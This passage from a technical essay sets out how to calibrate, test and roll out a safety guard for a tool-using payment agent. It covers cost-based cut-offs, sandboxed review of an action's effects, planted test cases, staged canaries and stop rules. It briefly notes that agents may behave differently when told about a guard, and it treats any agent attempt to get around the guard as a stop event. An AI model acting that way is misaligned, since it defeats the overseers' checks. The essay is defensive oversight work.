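Developers can correct a guard's scores afterwards. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw risk scores into probabilities, which reduced the average calibration error about 6.5-fold. But it used only 428 synthetic cases, about 64 of them for the final test, and its cut-offs were 10% and 30%. Checking a rating of 0.04% to within 30% of its value takes about 125,000 actions with that rating, because about 50 of them need to be harmful.

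A different base rate also shifts the estimates. Suppose the developers trained the guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Elkan's correction is simplest in odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*):

live odds = reported odds × live base odds / training base odds

The odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 1,999 in live use and 1 to 1 in the training set, so a true risk of 0.04% corresponds to a reported risk of 44%. The guard should therefore block at a reported risk of 44%. Applying the 0.04% cut-off to the uncorrected scores would block every action with a true risk above about 1 in 5 million. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless live actions each resemble their counterparts in the training set.

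### Tests of cost-based and consequence-based approval

One simple way to apply the rule is to tell a reviewing model how much each kind of error matters and let it decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They gave four AI reviewers 720 code changes, half of which had failed their tests. One version of the prompt weighted both kinds of error equally, while the other weighted approving a bad change ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, which lowers the cut-off from 50% to 9.1%.

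The new error penalties should have changed only the decisions, but they also changed the reported probability of failure by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. On a scale where rejecting everything gives a total penalty of 1, the reviewers' decisions under the ten-to-one prompt gave totals between 1.4 and 3.7. The researchers then used ordinary code to apply the ten-to-one rule to the probabilities the same reviewers had reported under equal penalties, and the total fell to between 1.0 and 1.13. The guard should therefore estimate risk without seeing the penalties, and a separate program should apply the cut-off.

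Even with that separation and a second model's score added, the system approved nothing at a cost ratio of ten to one. The invented company's ratio is 2,500 to one, but harm is also much rarer in its work. Multiplying the base odds by the cost ratio gives 1.25 for the company, 1 for the equal-cost test and 10 for the ten-to-one test. The company is therefore closer to the equal-cost test, where the combined system approved 58–68% of the changes.

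Models can learn to apply the rule. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, a small model made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as asking a person. Stating the costs raised this to only 64%, but also letting the model reason at length raised it to 79%. After training on worked examples, the model almost always chose correctly when the prompt gave its accuracy. Estimating that accuracy was harder than applying the rule, and when the prompt omitted it, the model made up estimates and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

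A guard can also have more than two choices. *CATWAY* (2026) lets a robot execute a request, ask about it or refuse it. Suppose a request is either clear or unsafe. With the paper's example losses, executing has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the request is unsafe is below 5.3%, refusing has the lowest above 60%, and asking has the lowest in between. The wholesaler's guard refers every action it blocks to a clerk. Refusing outright those that are almost certainly harmful would save the clerk's time.

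Consequence-based approval addresses the estimate by looking at what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records its effects and shows a summary to a reviewing model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

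The researchers hid harmful behaviour inside tools for 102 tasks and gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command. A reviewer that saw only the text could not tell them apart. Even with the whole conversation, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it was shown the observed effects, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only one safe twin (1.0%). Showing it predicted effects also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

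A trial run works only if the system can undo the action. The wholesaler could try a batch of account corrections on a copy of its ledger and see which accounts changed, but it can't try out a bank transfer.

### From a limit on harm to a false-allow rate

The cost rule doesn't enforce the company's limit. It caps the risk of each allowed action at 0.04%, whereas the limit requires that, on average, no more than 0.002% of proposals are harmful and run. If every allowed action were just under the cut-off, about 40 in 100,000 would be harmful, 20 times the limit.

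The guard may miss at most 4% of harmful proposals, because 50 of every 100,000 proposals are harmful and at most 2 of those may run. If it misses more at the cost-based cut-off, the company has to lower the cut-off and pay for more checks. Lowering it to 0.01% has the same effect as valuing each harmful action at about $20,000 instead of $5,000. *CORA* also bases its cut-off on the permitted amount of executed harm rather than on costs.

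A limit of 4% is demanding. In Kudum and colleagues' equal-cost test, the published approval rates and losses imply that the combined systems missed 42–60% of the bad changes, yet these systems still reduced the total cost. A guard can therefore be worth using under the cost rule even if it fails the 4% limit by a wide margin.

### Planted and natural cases

To show at 95% confidence that the guard misses at most 4%, the company needs

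*N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 = 73.4, so 74 harmful cases, all blocked

Finding 74 harmful cases in ordinary work takes about 148,000 proposals. The company could instead ignore the false-allow rate and directly bound the rate of harm among executed actions. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate above 2 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 audited actions with no harm.

The two numbers agree because they come from the same test. A guard at the limit would let through three harmful actions on average in either sample, and the probability of seeing none is then about 5%. Using natural harmful cases doesn't save any auditing either, because someone has to check every action the guard allowed to know that it missed none of them.

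Planting cases removes the need to search for them among ordinary actions. If a specialist paid $100 an hour takes an hour to write each realistic case, 74 cases cost $7,400, compared with $300,000 to check 150,000 ordinary actions at $2 each.

The calculation treats the base rate as known, but the company has to estimate it. Suppose clerks find 25 harmful proposals among 50,000. At 97.5% confidence, the base rate could be as high as 0.074%, in which case the guard could miss at most 2.7% of harmful proposals. To show that it meets this limit at 97.5% confidence, the guard would have to catch 135 planted cases without a miss, instead of 74. The direct audit doesn't need the base rate.

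Planted cases are less realistic than real ones. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode, with models from other companies as the agent and classifier, on two sets of planted tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks in one set and 62.7% in the other. A company that tested only on the first set would have badly misjudged how the guard would perform on the second.

Test setup can also matter. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for assessing changes to agents from their logs, notes that an agent may act differently if it has been told about a guard. Telling the agent about one made the paper's predictions of its live behaviour wrong.

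The wholesaler can base some planted cases on real past mistakes and frauds, and have people who didn't build the guard write the rest. It should pair each case with a similar but safe one, so that a guard can't pass by blocking anything unusual. It can then use the planted cases as a low-effort first test and decide whether to release based on results from live work.

### How fast the stages may grow

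After *n* actions without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *g* times as many actions, the expected harm that the record can't exclude is

*g* × *n* × 3/*n* = 3*g*

The result doesn't depend on *n*. Doubling the total record (*g* = 1) always risks up to three expected harms, whether it goes from 1,000 to 2,000 actions or from a million to two million. Going straight from 1,000 clean actions to a million more risks up to 3,000. Angell and colleagues found this kind of problem in language models, where harmful outputs too rare to show up in an ordinary evaluation would still occur at deployment scale.

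To keep the expected number of harms per stage to at most one, the operator has to set *g* no higher than one third. At *g* = 1/3, going from 1,000 to 150,000 clean actions takes 18 stages, compared with eight at *g* = 1 and four at *g* = 3.

An average can also hide a bad outcome, so the operator may prefer to limit the probability of exceeding a fixed number of harms. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to do this for ordinary software releases. The release team sets a total budget for harm and a small allowed probability of exceeding it, then divides that probability among the stages. Before each stage, an algorithm finds the largest group of users that keeps the risk of exceeding the remaining budget within that stage's share.

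Their formulas suit frequent, measurable outcomes. For rare harms, a simpler calculation gives the same kind of answer. If all harm rates seemed equally likely at first, the chance of at least *j* harms in the next stage is about [*g*/(1 + *g*)]^*j*. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally across three stages gives each about 1.7%.

| Harms the budget still allows | Largest next stage, as a multiple of the clean record |
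|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 |

A company that can't tolerate a single harm can therefore hardly expand its rollout based on a clean record alone. To expand faster, it needs another reason to expect little damage.

The best reason is that the harm is reversible. If the bank can recall nine wrong payments in ten, three expected harms leave an expected 0.3 permanent losses. A cap on the loss per action also helps, since three mistakes of at most $500 cost no more than $1,500. However, a clean record of small payments is poor evidence about large ones, so raising the cap should count as a new stage.

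Evidence from outside the live record can also justify growth. If the guard has passed the planted test at 4% and the base rate is at most 0.074%, at most about three harms are expected in the next 100,000 actions. A live record of 40,000 clean actions, used alone, gives a weaker limit of 7.5 expected harms. Strigini recommends keeping such weaker claims as a backup in case the main argument is wrong, so the company can still rely on the limit of 7.5 if the planted cases turn out to be unrealistic.

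Quick detection also helps, because it lets the company stop a stage before most of the harm has happened. The growth limit matters most for harm that is discovered late, such as a missing payment that the supplier reports after a month.

As weekly volume grows, the same evidence also covers less calendar time, as with the driverless fleets that Bishop and colleagues studied. For example, 40,000 actions take eight weeks at 5,000 a week but less than two weeks at 25,000 a week.

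### The complete plan

The company compares a good guard, which misses 1% of harmful actions, with one at the limit, which misses 4%. To give the good guard a reasonable chance of passing, it uses an acceptance plan that allows up to three harmful actions in 390,000. In the three canaries, the number allowed applies to all unattended actions since the first canary began.

| Stage | Proposals | Checked | Passes with at most | Stops at | Good guard passes | Guard at the limit passes | Largest expected harm |
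|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted cases | 192, none live | All | 3 misses | 4th miss | 87% | 5% | 0 |
| Approval of every action | 50,000 | All, before they run | 1 harmful action the guard would have allowed | 2nd | 97% | 74% | No more than today |
| Canary, 10% of traffic | 40,000 | All allowed actions, same day | 1 harmful action | 2nd | 98% | 81% | 3.8 |
| Canary, 25% | 100,000 | All allowed actions, same day | 2 in total | 3rd | 97% | 56% | 12 |
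| Canary, 50% | 250,000 | All allowed actions, same day | 3 in total | 4th | 89% | 10% | 11 |
| Full release, per quarter | 650,000 | 10% of allowed actions, at random | 2 found | 3rd | 99.6% | 86% | 13 |

Each stage's chance of passing is for a guard that has reached that stage. The good guard passes all three canaries 85% of the time, and the guard at the limit does so 4.6% of the time. When the first two stages are included, the good guard has a 72% chance of reaching full release.

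The last column shows how many harmful actions to expect if nobody stopped the stage and the true rate were the highest consistent with the previous stage's result. For example, one harmful action among the first canary's 40,000 actions is consistent with a rate of up to 4.74 in 40,000, or about 12 in the next 100,000. With same-day checks, the stop rule keeps the actual harm much lower. The three canaries together can cause up to four harmful actions, or about $20,000 in losses, plus any that run before the clerks catch up on their checks.

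The first two canaries catch only very bad guards. A guard that missed 17% of harmful actions, like Claude Code's auto mode at launch, would have a 15% chance of passing the first canary and almost no chance of passing the second. A guard at the limit would usually pass the first and often the second. Only the third canary, with 250,000 actions, reliably stops it. The planted cases would stop it 95% of the time, but only if they are as hard to catch as real ones.

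Clerks check every allowed action in the canary stages because an unchecked action can do harm without adding to the evidence. The company therefore saves no labour until full release. The checks cost about $780,000, the same as checking those actions today. After release, a 10% audit costs $520,000 a year, compared with $5.2 million for full review.

The smaller audit finds problems more slowly. On average, about ten harmful actions happen for each one it finds, whatever the harm rate. If the guard deteriorated to a 17% miss rate, finding one would take a little over two weeks on average. The company should therefore also investigate every supplier complaint, but keep complaints separate from the random sample.

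The plan assumes that clerks recognise every harmful action they check. If they catch only 80%, the 390,000 actions provide as much evidence as 312,000, and the upper bound rises from 2 to 2.5 in 100,000. The company could measure the share they catch by planting known harmful cases in the audit queue, then lengthen the canaries to compensate.

It also assumes that failures are independent. Treating each invoice separately makes this more plausible, but one wrong entry in a supplier's file could cause errors in many payments. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows that after a long run without failures, assuming independence can give the highest confidence in reliability that an assessor's beliefs allow. The table's numbers are therefore minimum sample sizes.

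### Stopping, restarting and permanent approval

Software should stop the agent when the count in the table is reached. Any clerk should also be able to stop it at once, without asking the team that built it. The agent should restart only after the finance director and somebody outside that team have found the cause and agreed to the restart.

Some events should stop the rollout whatever the count. These include a loss above $50,000, two harmful actions with the same cause, and any attempt by the agent to get around the guard. If the count were the only criterion, the first canary would continue after one very large loss.

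After each canary, the agent goes back to full approval for 30 days so that late complaints can come in. A complaint about an unattended action counts towards the total even if the clerk who checked the action saw nothing wrong. With these pauses, the plan takes about 40 weeks, and the company will probably want to change the model or its instructions at least once in that time.

A new model, prompt, tool or type of payment restarts the canary count. Raising the guard's cut-off also restarts it, because the guard would then allow actions it used to block. Old logs can reduce the retesting. *AGENT-RISK* replays each logged case until the new version acts differently from the old one. If it never does, the old outcome still applies, provided nothing else has changed.

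Suppose a new model proposes the same action as the old one for 97% of the 390,000 logged invoices. Clerks then judge only the other 11,700 proposals, at a cost of about $23,000. The replay requires logs with the exact inputs and random seeds, and a computing setup that produces the same output each time. It can't show how the new model would handle invoices unlike the old ones, so the company still needs a new canary, but it can justify larger early stages.

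A stricter cut-off is easier to assess if a blocked action ends the task or waits for a clerk than if the agent can try again, because the old log doesn't show what the agent would try. Zhao and colleagues tested two such retry rules for a coding agent. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide on either rule. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The wholesaler should therefore save the state before every block. It should also log when harm occurred, because without those times the upper limit on harm under a stricter rule was up to 2.5 times as high.

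*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they can do. Some are always denied, some are always allowed, and a person decides the rest. In the wholesaler's plan, the agent may always read invoices and draft payments but may never switch off logging. The guard handles ordinary payments and corrections up to $10,000.

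A person must still approve larger payments, deletions of financial records and changes to a supplier's bank details, however long the agent's clean record is. OATS likewise has classes of action that never qualify for promotion. A wrong bank detail would redirect every later payment to that supplier, and each of those payments could look normal to the guard.
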